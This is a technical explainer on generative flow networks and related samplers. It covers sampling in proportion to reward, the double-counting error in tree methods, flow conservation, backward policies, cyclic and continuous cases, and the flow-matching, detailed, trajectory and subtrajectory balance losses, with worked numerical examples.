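# Sampling Plans and Outputs in Proportion to Reward: Generative Flow Networks and Related Samplers

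## Sampling in proportion to reward, and how it differs from maximizing

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a machine-learning model that builds objects piece by piece, such as molecules from fragments. It is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward, so an object with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), with drug discovery in mind. The name comes from treating probability as a fluid that flows through the construction steps. GFlowNets belong to a larger family of learned samplers. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards the highest-scoring objects.

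Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step at each stage of construction. Following it from the empty start to the end yields one finished output, x. A scorer then gives x a raw score r(x), which can be any number, including a negative one. The scorer may be a physics simulator, a verifier that checks whether an answer is correct, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict such judgements. The positive reward R(x) is the weight that sets how often x should appear, and it may be the raw score or a function of it. The expected return is the average score of the policy's outputs, each weighted by the probability that the policy produces it.

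Suppose there are only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with scores of 5, 4 and 1. A policy that picks each a third of the time has an expected return of about 3.3. Moving probability from B or C to A always raises the expected return, so the best policy always produces A, for an expected return of 5, and never produces B, even though B is nearly as good. This follows from the objective rather than from a failure of training, because the expected return can't exceed the highest score, and producing only A is enough to reach it. If A and B both scored 5, splitting evenly between them would give the same expected return as always producing A.

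Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training gets there. When a policy follows the gradient of the expected return, the push on each output equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. A frequent output therefore gets a bigger push than a rare one with the same advantage. If the policy in the example starts at 10% A, 80% B and 10% C, its average score is 3.8. A has an advantage of 1.2 and B only 0.2, but A's push is 0.12 and B's is 0.16, so B at first pulls further ahead of A, the better output. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the policy must end up on very few outputs, and that the starting values determine which ones. The second claim looks too strong. In this example, the average rises above 4 as C fades, so B's advantage turns negative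 and A takes over. Real training uses a limited number of samples, though, and A may have stopped appearing in them by then.

### One phrase, four targets

A proportional sampler tries to match a target distribution instead of maximizing the average score. The target gives each output x the probability R(x)/Z, where Z, the partition function, is the sum of R(x) over all possible outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the raw scores in the example are used directly as R, Z is 10 and the target is 50% A, 40% B and 10% C. Matching this target lowers the average score to 4.2, from 5 when always choosing A, but produces B 40% of the time.

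"Proportional to reward" can mean at least four different things in the literature, and the same three scores come out quite differently under each.

| Probability proportional to | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (maximizer, for comparison) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| R(x) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.2 |
| R(x)² | 60% | 38% | 2% | 4.5 |
| exp(r(x)) | 72% | 27% | 1% | 4.7 |
| reference model × exp(r(x)) | 25% | 74% | 0.5% | 4.2 |

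Raising R to a power above 1 shifts more of the probability to high-reward outputs. With a power of 4, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 71%, 29% and 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues tried the same power on molecules, and the rewards of the generated molecules shifted upwards, as expected.

In the exponential form, exp(βr(x)), the inverse temperature β sets how sharply the target favours high scores. The example splits about 39/35/26 at β = 0.1 and matches the table at β = 1, while A gets more than 99% at β = 5. The relative probability of two candidates depends on the difference between their scores, whereas under R(x) it depends on their ratio. Adding 10 to every score leaves the exponential target unchanged but flattens the plain one to 37.5/35/27.5. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the exponential target almost pure A, with no effect on the plain one. The choice of units can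 therefore determine how varied a sampler's outputs are, though it doesn't affect which candidate a maximizer picks. The exponential form also handles negative scores, which the first two forms cannot do in general.

The last form matters most for language models. Developers usually fine-tune an existing model (train it further) and keep a frozen copy of the original as the reference model. The target probability of an output x is then proportional to the reference model's probability of x multiplied by exp(βr(x)). The table assumes a reference model that produces A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. B ends up more likely than A because the reference model produces it 8 times as often, while A's extra point of score at β = 1 raises its probability relative to B by a factor of only 2.7.

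Many people who fine-tune language models are aiming for this target without having chosen it. Their usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) sets out the known result that the exact optimum of this objective is the reference model times an exponential of the score. (Its β is the weight of the penalty, the inverse of β here.) In the example, always answering A gives 5 minus a penalty of 2.3, or 2.7. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives 3.8 with no penalty. The 25/74/0.5 mixture gives about 4.07, the highest value any policy can reach. Reinforcement learning with such a penalty is therefore not maximization in the sense of the first row.

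### Why nobody can compute Z, and what amortization buys

With three outputs, we can compute Z in one line of addition. For small molecules, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) repeats an estimate of around 10^60 feasible candidates. The first GFlowNet experiments built molecules only from ready-made fragments, but even that allows up to 10^16 states, and scoring them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years. Text has even more possibilities, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows roughly 10^470 sequences of 100 words.

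Sometimes an estimate of Z is enough. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that passes or fails each answer, and a target distribution that keeps the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions. Z for a given question is then the share of the reference model's answers that pass, which one can estimate by sampling answers from that model. However, an estimate of Z does not by itself produce samples from the target.

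The older way of drawing from R(x)/Z without knowing Z is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a long random walk through the space of outputs. It uses only ratios of probabilities, which don't depend on Z. For example, A is 5/4 as likely as B whatever Z is. The simplest version proposes a small change to the current output and accepts it if R goes up. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability equal to the new R divided by the old. Given enough steps, the walk visits every output in proportion to its reward.

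The number of steps needed can be very large because high-reward outputs tend to cluster in modes, distinct regions with poor outputs in between. If the only route from A to B leads through C, a walk at A accepts the step to C one time in five. If C's reward were 0.001, it would accept the step one time in 5,000. In high dimensions, the time to cross from one mode to another tends to grow exponentially.

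An amortized sampler does this search once, during training, and then draws each sample in a single pass. In the first GFlowNet paper, Bengio and colleagues compared the two approaches on a four-dimensional grid that had 16 rewarded regions near its corners and was small enough to compute Z exactly. As they lowered the reward between the corners, the random walk took far longer to visit every region, while the GFlowNet slowed only slightly.

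This advantage depends on the rewards having a pattern that a network can learn. Jain and colleagues give the example of three known modes at three corners of a rectangle. A trained network may guess that a fourth lies at the remaining corner, whereas a random walk doesn't learn from its earlier attempts. If the modes are scattered without any such structure, amortization doesn't help. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) states that training would then be as intractable as the random walk it replaces.

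### Two ways of measuring the mismatch

A trained sampler never matches its target perfectly. Two common measures of the mismatch are the reverse and forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which are zero when the two distributions agree and grow as the distributions become more different. If q is the sampler's distribution and p is the target, reverse KL averages log(q(x)/p(x)) over the sampler's outputs, and forward KL averages log(p(x)/q(x)) over outputs drawn from the target.

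A target might have two modes, left and right, with 49.5% of the probability each, and a valley of poor outputs between them with the remaining 1%. One sampler nearly misses the right-hand mode, putting 98% of its outputs on the left, 1% in the valley and 1% on the right. A second sampler puts a third of its outputs in each region. Reverse KL is lower for the lopsided sampler (0.63, against 0.91 for the even one), while forward KL is lower for the even sampler (0.36 against 1.59). Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own outputs, and the lopsided sampler so rarely visits the right-hand mode that the loss barely affects the average. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, about half of which fall in that mode.

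This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering." The distinction matters for fine-tuning because maximizing the penalized objective described above is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that β times the average score, minus the divergence from the reference model, equals log Z minus the reverse KL to the target. For the policy that always answers A, this gives 2.7 = 4.07 − 1.38.

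Kruszewski and colleagues accordingly blame reverse KL for the narrow range of answers that language models give after reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that the labels hold only when the sampler comes from a family too restricted to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two modes. A flexible model trained to the optimum reaches zero on both measures and reproduces both modes, so if its output is still narrow, the target was narrow. This is correct about the optimum, but it leaves open how close a real training run gets, and a large network that can represent two modes may still stop at one.

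The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are easy to mix up. In one section of their review, Jain and colleagues correctly describe variational inference, a standard fitting method, as minimizing reverse KL, but in another they describe it as minimizing forward KL.

### The original motive: batches of guesses under an uncertain score

Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets with drug discovery in mind. Laboratory tests of candidate drugs are expensive, but a laboratory can run many at once, so researchers work in rounds. They fit a fast predictive model to existing measurements, use it to generate a batch of promising candidates, test the batch, and refit the model on the results. Even considering computation alone, sampling suits this process well, because the work of drawing a batch grows in proportion to its size, while the work of comparing candidates pair by pair grows at least with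 the square. The difference is large for a batch of a hundred thousand candidates.

The stronger reason is that the model computing the reward may be wrong. Its output is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want, and drug design uses several layers of proxies. In the first large GFlowNet experiment, the reward came from a neural network trained on 300,000 molecules to predict the output of a docking program, which estimates how tightly a molecule binds to one protein. Tight binding suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a molecule will work as a medicine. Jain and colleagues point out that a molecule chosen for binding alone could also bind to many other proteins and be toxic.

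Suppose the proxy overestimates A's reward, and laboratory tests show that A is worthless. A maximizer would have filled a batch of ten with A, or in practice with A and its near copies, so the round would reveal only that A fails. A batch of ten drawn from the 50/40/10 target has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one B. About half of the batch is still wasted, because the sampler relies solely on the proxy and therefore produces A most often.

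In this story, A is an exploited peak, a set of outputs that the proxy scores highly even though their true quality doesn't merit it. Mode collapse is a different problem, in which a trained policy fails to produce some of the modes. Researchers first described it in generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, which often reproduced only a few of the varieties in their training data. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same failure in a GFlowNet, using a grid with a rewarded region near each of its four corners. The model finds the lower-left region and misses the other three.

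Losing variety and rewarding the wrong thing are separate harms, although discussions of language models often treat them as one. Sinha and colleagues note that several earlier works attribute the narrowing of outputs to faulty rewards, but object that it persists even under careful tuning. Either harm can occur alone. If A's reward of 5 is correct, a policy that produces only A has lost B without exploiting any error in the reward. A sampler can also produce a thousand different molecules that all score well because of the same error in the docking program.

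Jain and colleagues' argument that variety protects against a bad proxy therefore holds only if some of the modes are sound and somebody finds out which ones. In drug discovery, laboratory tests identify them before anyone takes the drug. A chatbot's answer usually goes straight to the person who asked, so if half of the answers are A, half of the users get A, whether or not A is sound.

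## How a flow network turns rewards into step-by-step choices

A GFlowNet builds an object in small steps, such as choosing which fragment to attach next, and receives a reward only when the object is complete. To generate finished objects in proportion to their rewards, it must make each early choice reflect the rewards of the objects that choice can lead to, and those rewards are easy to add up incorrectly.

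### States, steps and trajectories

A state is a partly or fully built object, and a step leads from one state to another. Together they form a graph, with states as points and allowed steps as arrows. If steps can only add parts, no path can return to an earlier state, and the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Every trajectory begins at the same start, usually the empty object, and ends with a stop step that marks the object as finished. The stop step need not be available in every state because, as Holeczek and colleagues point out, some intermediate states may not be valid outputs.

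A small example shows the main difficulty. Suppose the objects are sets made from two items, a and b. The sampler adds the items one at a time, in either order, and may stop once the set contains at least one. The rewards are 1 for {a}, 1 for {b} and 2 for {a,b}, so Z is 4 and the target is 25% {a}, 25% {b} and 50% {a,b}.

The graph has seven steps. From the empty set, the sampler can add a or b. From {a} it can stop or add b, from {b} it can stop or add a, and from {a,b} it can only stop. This allows four trajectories, two of which end at {a,b}.

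Real objects usually have far more routes. Ten items can be added to a set in more than 3.6 million orders, and software can assemble the same molecule from its fragments in many orders. Text written from left to right is an exception. The only way to reach a given sentence is to add the last word to the rest of it, so the graph is a tree.

### Counting the same reward twice

In the example, choosing each step in proportion to the total reward still reachable after it produces {a,b} too often. Adding a first leaves {a} and {a,b} within reach, for a total reward of 3. Adding b first also gives 3, so the sampler picks either with equal probability. At {a}, stopping gives a reward of 1 and adding b gives 2, so the sampler stops a third of the time. The same happens at {b}. The sampler therefore produces {a} and {b} with probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 17%, each. It produces {a,b} the remaining 67%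 of the time, instead of the correct 50%.

The mistake happens at the start, where the two options have a combined value of 6 even though the rewards add up to only 4, because the reward of {a,b} is counted once for each route. Bengio and colleagues prove that, in general, this method samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of trajectories that lead to x. When every object has a single route, n(x) is always 1 and the method is exact. They find the same error in an earlier proportional sampling method by Buesing and colleagues (2019), which treats the graph as a tree. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random, also has this error unless its rewards are corrected.

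The error grows quickly with the size of the object. A set of three items can be built in 6 orders and a set of ten in 3,628,800, so if the two sets have equal rewards, the tree method produces the larger one about 600,000 times as often. Bengio and colleagues warn that large molecules would be exponentially more likely than small ones. A chemist would get large molecules whether or not they had high rewards. Writing the molecule as a line of text doesn't necessarily help, since the standard notation can describe one molecule in several ways.

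### Flow that is conserved

A GFlowNet avoids the double count by dividing the reward for {a,b} among the routes that lead to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain the idea in *Unifying Generative Models with GFlowNets and Beyond* by comparing it to water running through a network of pipes. Each step is a pipe, and all the water enters at the start and drains away at the finished objects. The flow F(s→s′) is the amount of water that moves from state s to state s′, and F(s) is the total that passes through s.

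These flows have to satisfy a conservation rule: at every state between the start and the end, as much water flows out as flows in. The water reaching a finished object x must also equal its reward, a boundary condition written F(x) = R(x). This form of the condition applies only when x is definitely finished. In the example, the state {a} isn't, because the sampler may still add b. For such states, *GFlowNet Foundations* applies the condition to the stop step, so the water that leaves {a} by stopping must equal its reward of 1, however much flows on to {a,b}.

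We can fill in the flows by working backwards. Two units must drain at {a,b}. Suppose one arrives from {a} and one from {b}. Then {a} must drain one unit and pass one on, so it needs two units from the start. The same is true of {b}. The start therefore supplies four units, which equals Z.

The forward policy chooses each step in proportion to its flow:

P_F(s′ | s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

At the start, a and b are equally likely. At {a}, stopping and adding b are also equally likely, since each carries one unit. So the sampler ends at {a} a quarter of the time, at {b} a quarter of the time, and at {a,b} half the time.

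### Why this always works

The proof that Bengio and colleagues give for the general case is short. It shows that the probability of visiting any state s is F(s) divided by the flow at the start. This is true of the start itself, which every trajectory visits, so its probability is 1. For any other state s′, assume that the claim already holds for all its parents, the states from which one step leads to s′. To visit s′, the sampler has to visit one of these parents and then take the step to s′. Adding up over the parents gives

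P(s′) = Σ P(s) × F(s→s′)/F(s) = Σ F(s)/F(start) × F(s→s′)/F(s) = Σ F(s→s′)/F(start)

The F(s) terms cancel, and the flows into s′ add up to F(s′) by conservation, so P(s′) = F(s′)/F(start). In a graph without cycles, we can order the states so that parents come before children, so the claim holds for every state by induction from the start.

The sampler produces a finished object x with probability R(x)/F(start). Each trajectory ends at exactly one object, so these probabilities add up to 1, and F(start) must equal Z, the sum of all the rewards. The probability of producing x is therefore R(x)/Z, however many routes lead to x.

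The probabilities of visiting the unfinished states don't add up to 1, because one trajectory passes through several of them. In the example, the sampler always visits the start, and it visits {a} and {b} 50% of the time each.

Conservation can be checked at each state using only the flows into and out of it, without listing trajectories or knowing Z in advance. If it holds at every state, outputs are sampled in proportion to reward. Checking states instead of trajectories can greatly reduce the work. With ten items, there are 5,120 different steps that add an item, but about 3.6 million orders in which to build the full set alone.

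This saving relies on the forward policy having no memory, which means that the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the sampler got there. In a flow with memory, water that entered {a,b} from {a} could behave differently afterwards from water that entered from {b}. *GFlowNet Foundations* proves that for every such flow there is exactly one memoryless flow with the same amount of water in each pipe. Since the pipes into the end determine the output proportions, the memoryless flow produces outputs in the same proportions.

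The proof assumes that the flows balance exactly. A large graph has too many flows to set by hand, so a neural network estimates them, and a training loss penalizes any imbalance in the estimates.

### The backward policy picks one flow among many

The even split of the water flowing into {a,b} was arbitrary. The rewards in the example fix the three stop flows, which leaves four unknown flows and only three conservation equations. One flow is therefore free, so any positive split of the two units would have worked.

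A backward policy settles this. Given a state, it assigns a probability to each of its parents, which amounts to a guess about which step came last. If P_B(s | s′) is the probability that s came just before s′, then

F(s→s′) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

The calculation starts at the finished objects, where the rewards determine the flow, and works backward, dividing the flow at each state among its parents until it reaches the start. *GFlowNet Foundations* proves that the rewards and a backward policy together determine exactly one memoryless flow. The table gives all seven flows for two backward policies: the uniform one, which treats all parents as equally likely, and one under which b was the last item added to {a,b} three-quarters of the time.

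| Step | Uniform backward policy | b last 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start → {a} | 2 | 2.5 |
| Start → {b} | 2 | 1.5 |
| {a} → stop | 1 | 1 |
| {b} → stop | 1 | 1 |
| {a} → {a,b} | 1 | 1.5 |
| {b} → {a,b} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {a,b} → stop | 2 | 2 |

With the lopsided policy, the sampler adds element a first 62.5% of the time and stops there in 40% of those cases, so {a} is again 25% of the output. The other two shares are also unchanged. The reward therefore controls how often the sampler produces {a,b}, but the backward policy controls how often it adds a first. This makes no difference if only the finished set matters. If the trajectory also matters, as with a plan whose steps could come in several orders, the designer should know that the backward policy, not the reward, determines how often each order occurs.

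*GFlowNet Foundations* lists some alternatives to the uniform policy. A designer could favour short routes, or let the network learn whichever backward policy makes the forward policy easiest to train. An extreme option is to allow only one order, for example by requiring a to be added before b. All the flow into {a,b} then comes through {a}, and the graph in effect becomes a tree, for which simply adding up rewards would have been enough. However, the sampler can no longer get from {b} to {a,b}.

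Walking backwards also produces training examples from known objects. Bengio and colleagues tried this on a 30-by-30 grid, where a trajectory runs from one corner to a chosen cell. They built one dataset by picking cells evenly across the grid and walking back to the start through random parents, and another from random forward walks. The network trained on the backward walks matched its target much better, because its examples covered the grid more evenly. They left many cells out of both datasets to test whether the network could generalize, and did no tuning, so the result is more an illustration than a careful comparison.

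### The first test: a grid with sixteen peaks

The main experiment in the 2021 paper used the four-dimensional grid described earlier, where lowering the reward between the peaks slowed a random walk far more than it slowed a GFlowNet. The grid has 8 cells along each dimension, or 4,096 in total. The sampler starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), and at each step it either raises one coordinate by one or stops. Every cell has a small base reward R0. Cells near a corner get an extra 0.5, and small patches within these corner regions get another 2, which creates 16 peaks.

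Bengio and colleagues set R0 to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At 0.1, a peak has 26 times the reward of an ordinary cell, but ordinary cells are so numerous that they still make up most of the target distribution. At 0.001, a peak has about 2,500 times the reward, and ordinary cells make up only a few percent of the distribution.

Counting paths correctly is essential on this grid. There are 24 routes to the peak nearest the start, at (1, 1, 1, 1), and about 2.3 trillion to the one at (6, 6, 6, 6). A sampler that made the tree error would visit the far peak almost 100 billion times as often as the near one, although both have the same reward.

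Bengio and colleagues measured the average gap between the target probability of each cell and how often a method actually produced it. They also counted how many peaks each method had visited at least once. They averaged the results over 10 runs and compared the GFlowNet with three baselines:

- A Metropolis–Hastings random walk, a standard form of MCMC, could also lower coordinates, so that it was able to move back and forth between peaks. It needed exponentially more samples than the GFlowNet to reach the same accuracy.
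- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found all the peaks, but much more slowly than the GFlowNet. It also needed an unusually large bonus for randomness, with a weight of 0.5 where values far below 1 are normal.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm with a bonus for randomness, found at most 10 of the 16 peaks.

The comparison with the random walk is the most informative, because the random walk has the same target as the GFlowNet. PPO and SAC have different objectives and didn't correct for the number of routes, so it is not surprising that they didn't match R(x)/Z. The grid's regular pattern also favours a neural network, with a peak at every combination of the same two positions along each dimension.

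On a smaller, two-dimensional grid of 64 cells, the GFlowNet's output matched the target almost perfectly in a sample of 30,000. Bengio and colleagues also examined its routes to the peak at (6, 6). It used many routes, but more often those that passed near other corners. They attribute this to the location of the other peaks and to accidents early in training. Their loss didn't specify a backward policy, so the network learned one of infinitely many valid flows.

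They then ran the grid task in rounds, as in drug discovery, with batches of 16 cells. The first proxy was a statistical model fitted to 512 cells that included 4 of the 16 peaks. The GFlowNet found 10 peaks within 5 rounds. The random walk took 10 rounds to find as many, and PPO found only 8 by the end. The GFlowNet's ten best cells were also further apart, at 0.83 on average, compared with 0.61 for the random walk and 0.51 for PPO. This supports the case for variety when a proxy is fitted to data that misses most of the good regions. It doesn't test what happens when a proxy gives a high score to a bad region, because the grid had no such region.

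### Graphs with cycles

The proof works only if parents come before children, which is impossible when a trajectory can return to an earlier state, as with a Rubik's Cube, where any turn can be undone. Designers can often avoid the problem by allowing only additions, as in the molecule and grid experiments. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that cycles matter mainly when the designer has little control over the graph, for example because the steps come from a black-box simulation.

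Conservation alone no longer limits how large the flows can be, because flow can circulate. Adding a unit of flow around a loop raises the inflow and outflow of every state on the loop by the same amount, so the flows still balance and the rewards don't change. A sampler that follows such a flow may go round the loop many times before it stops. One remedy is to include a step counter in the state, so that reaching s after three steps differs from reaching it after five. This removes the cycles but makes the number of states infinite. The alternative is to look for the valid flow with the smallest total.

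When a graph has cycles, flow also has to be defined as an expected number of visits instead of a probability. Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments*, use an example in which the sampler goes from a to b to c, and at c either stops or returns to b with equal probability. If the flow along each step is the probability that the sampler ever takes it, 1.5 units enter b (1 from a and 0.5 from c) but only 1 leaves. If the flow is instead the expected number of times the sampler takes the step, 2 units enter b and 2 leave. In a graph without cycles, the sampler can visit a state at most once, so the two definitions agree.

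The backward policy also becomes more important. Morozov and colleagues prove that any fixed backward policy that gives every parent a positive probability still determines exactly one forward policy, and that its trajectories have a finite average length. But that length can be impractical. On a four-dimensional grid with 20 cells per side and steps in both directions, it was several orders of magnitude greater than on a 7-by-7 grid. Learning the backward policy can shorten the trajectories, but with the usual losses and no further precaution, their length on the large grid grew without limit.

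The precaution is a penalty on flow. Brunswic and colleagues showed in 2024 that the average length of a trajectory is at most the total flow through the intermediate states, divided by Z. According to *Stop the Sampler! Classifier-Based Adaptive Stopping for Sampling Kernels* (2026), Morozov and colleagues then showed that the two are equal, so reducing the total flow is the same as shortening the average trajectory. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) builds on the same equality.

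A stronger penalty makes sampling faster but less accurate. Morozov and colleagues tested this on orderings of 20 items, a space of about 2.4 × 10^18 possibilities. With a strong penalty, trajectories averaged 3.2 steps and the average reward of the samples was off by 6.4%. With a penalty 100 times weaker, trajectories averaged about 7.5 steps and the error fell to 3.5%.

### Continuous objects

Some objects include continuous quantities, such as the angles between parts of a molecule. Any exact angle has probability zero, so the theory must use probability densities and replace sums over parents with integrals. *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the balance conditions carry over with this change. The guarantee then applies to regions instead of single objects. The sampler lands in a region with probability equal to the region's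 total reward divided by the total reward of the whole space.

Three requirements that a finite DAG meets automatically now need checking. The sampler must be able to reach every part of the space from the start, and the number of steps must have an upper limit. The densities must also be over the states it reaches, not over its actions. Suppose an action is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the new state is twice that number. The density over actions is 1, but the states are spread over a range twice as wide, so their density is 1/2. A method that ignores this stretching gets the flows wrong. Lahlou and colleagues find this mistake in an earlier attempt by Li and colleagues (2023), whose test problems also contained regions that the sampler couldn't reach. If an action adds an amount to the current state, there is no stretching to correct for.

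Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, are a special case of flow networks. Zhang and colleagues show that the denoising steps act as the forward policy, and the fixed procedure that adds noise to a training image acts as the backward policy. The state has to include the time as well as the picture, because otherwise the process could return to an earlier picture and create a cycle. The target comes from a collection of images, so there is no reward function to evaluate.

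## The losses that train the sampler

A training loss for a GFlowNet should be zero only when the estimated flows balance. Four losses of this kind are standard. Each starts from an equation that exact flows satisfy, divides the left side by the right, takes the logarithm, and squares it. The logarithm is called the residual. Because the loss depends on a ratio, an estimate that is double the true flow gives the same loss (about 0.48) whether the true flow is 1,000 or 0.001. This is useful in large graphs, where the start carries the combined flow of all objects and a late step may carry the flow of only one.

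| Loss | What has to balance | What the network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow into and out of one state | Flow along each step |
| Detailed balance | Flow along one step, computed from either end | Flow through each state, forward policy, backward policy |
| Trajectory balance | A complete trajectory | One estimate of Z, forward policy, backward policy |
| Subtrajectory balance | Any stretch of a trajectory | Flow through each state, forward policy, backward policy |

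### Balancing one state or one step

Flow matching is the loss from the first GFlowNet paper. It applies the conservation rule directly, so at an unfinished state s the loss is

(log [Σ F(s″→s) / Σ F(s→s′)])²

where the upper sum runs over the parents of s and the lower one over its children. At a finished object, the reward replaces the lower sum.

The upper sum is slow to compute because the network outputs only the flows that leave a state. Finding the flow into a state means running the network on every parent. In *Trajectory balance*, Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) measured a speed-up of up to five times on the fragment-based molecule task from a loss that doesn't need the parents' flows.

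Detailed balance, which comes from *GFlowNet Foundations*, also avoids this cost. Its condition is

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

Both sides equal the flow along the step from s to s′. In the {a,b} graph with the uniform backward policy, both are 1, because {a} has a flow of 2 and adds b half of the time, and {a,b} has a flow of 2, half of which comes from {a}.

These two losses are slow to assign credit to early steps. Suppose a network has balanced a trajectory of 100 steps, but the reward at the end turns out to be ten times the value used to balance it. Only the last residual is then nonzero. The update corrects the flow just before the end, which puts the previous step out of balance, so the correction may take about 100 updates to reach the first choice. *GFlowNet Foundations* compares this to temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts each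 state's estimated value towards that of the next state. In practice the delay is shorter, because one network handles all the states and an update for a late state also changes its outputs for early ones.

Whitammer and colleagues tested the effect of trajectory length with sequences of 120 bits, which the sampler wrote in words of 1 to 10 bits. Flow matching fitted the target better when longer words made the trajectories shorter. Trajectory balance fitted it best at every word length.

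### Balancing a whole trajectory

If we multiply the detailed-balance equations along a complete trajectory τ, the flow of each intermediate state appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is the trajectory balance condition:

Ẑ × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory, P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities from x to the start, and Ẑ is the network's estimate of Z.

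This condition guarantees correct sampling. The backward probabilities of all trajectories that end at x add up to 1, because every backward walk from x ends at the start. Summing the condition over these trajectories therefore gives Ẑ times the probability of producing x on the left-hand side and R(x) on the right. So x appears with probability R(x)/Ẑ, and since these probabilities add up to 1 over all x, Ẑ equals Z.

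In the {a,b} graph, one trajectory adds a, then adds b, then stops. With Z = 4 and the uniform backward policy, the right side is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the trajectory balances if its forward probability is 1/4. If the network gives it a probability of 1/8, the ratio of the left side to the right is 0.5 and the loss is (log 0.5)², or about 0.48. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-probability of each step is twice the residual, or −1.39, so a single update corrects the first choice as directly as the last.

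The drawback is that every step shares the correction, including steps that were already right. The sampler might reach the probability of 1/8 by adding a first with probability 1/2, which is correct, and then adding b with probability only 1/4. The update still raises the probability of adding a first. On trajectories that stop at {a}, the residual is log 1.5, or 0.41, and the update lowers that probability again. The two effects mostly cancel over many trajectories, but in a small batch they increase the variance of the gradient. Detailed balance with correct state flows would have left the first step unchanged.

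The training loop is short:

1. Set up networks for the forward and backward policies, and a single trainable number, log Ẑ.
2. Build an object x from the empty start, choosing each step with the current forward policy or a more random version of it.
3. Score x and convert the score into a positive reward R(x).
4. Compute the residual: log Ẑ, plus the log forward probabilities of the steps, minus log R(x), minus the log backward probabilities.
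5. Square the residual and average it over a batch of trajectories.
6. Adjust the networks and log Ẑ to reduce this average, treating the sampled trajectories as fixed data.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

On the grid tasks, a million trajectories took Whitammer and colleagues about two hours on one processor core. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for the networks and 0.1 for log Ẑ. Their optimizer changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every update. On the easiest four-dimensional grid, log Z is about 6.3, so log Ẑ would need more than 6,000 updates to reach it from 0 at a rate of 0.001, but only about 60 at 0.1. The next higher rate they tried for the networks, 0.01, caused rapid mode collapse. A sampler can therefore lose modes during training even though its loss is zero only when it matches the full target distribution.

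The choice of backward policy also affects training speed. On a 64-by-64 grid, training was much faster when the network learned both policies than when the backward policy was uniform. The sampler that learned both tended to take all its steps in one direction before turning to the other. A designer can also choose the backward policy to control which substructures get credit for the reward. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) proposes a backward policy that sends more flow through substructures that several objects share. The method first trains the backward policy towards this pattern, then freezes it and trains the forward policy with trajectory balance.

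### Balancing stretches of a trajectory

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, developed a compromise between the local losses and trajectory balance. For any stretch of a trajectory, from state s to a later state s′, exact flows satisfy

F(s) × (forward probabilities from s to s′) = F(s′) × (backward probabilities from s′ to s)

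If s′ is a finished object, the reward R(s′) replaces the flow F(s′). The loss is called detailed balance when the stretch is a single step and trajectory balance when it is a complete trajectory. On a tree, the same loss is known in reinforcement learning as path consistency learning.

A trajectory of n steps contains n(n+1)/2 stretches, or 7,260 for 120 steps. The subtrajectory balance loss is a weighted average of their squared residuals, in which a stretch of length k has weight λ^k. The average reduces to single steps as λ approaches zero and to the complete trajectory as λ grows without limit. At λ = 0.9, a stretch of ten steps has 39% of the weight of a single step. The extra stretches add little computation, because the network still runs only once on each state and the rest is addition.

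The loss on a short stretch replaces the rest of the trajectory with a learned state flow. This reduces variance by removing the randomness of the later steps, but it adds bias, because early in training the learned flow is wrong and the average gradient differs from that of trajectory balance. Madan and colleagues measured both effects on an 8-by-8 grid, using separate parameters for each state. They compared the direction of the average gradient over 1,024 trajectories with that of smaller batches. Gradients were most consistent with detailed balance, least consistent with trajectory balance, and in between with subtrajectory balance. Midway through training, a batch of 64 estimated the full trajectory-balance gradient better with the subtrajectory loss than with trajectory balance itself, because the reduction in noise outweighed the added bias.

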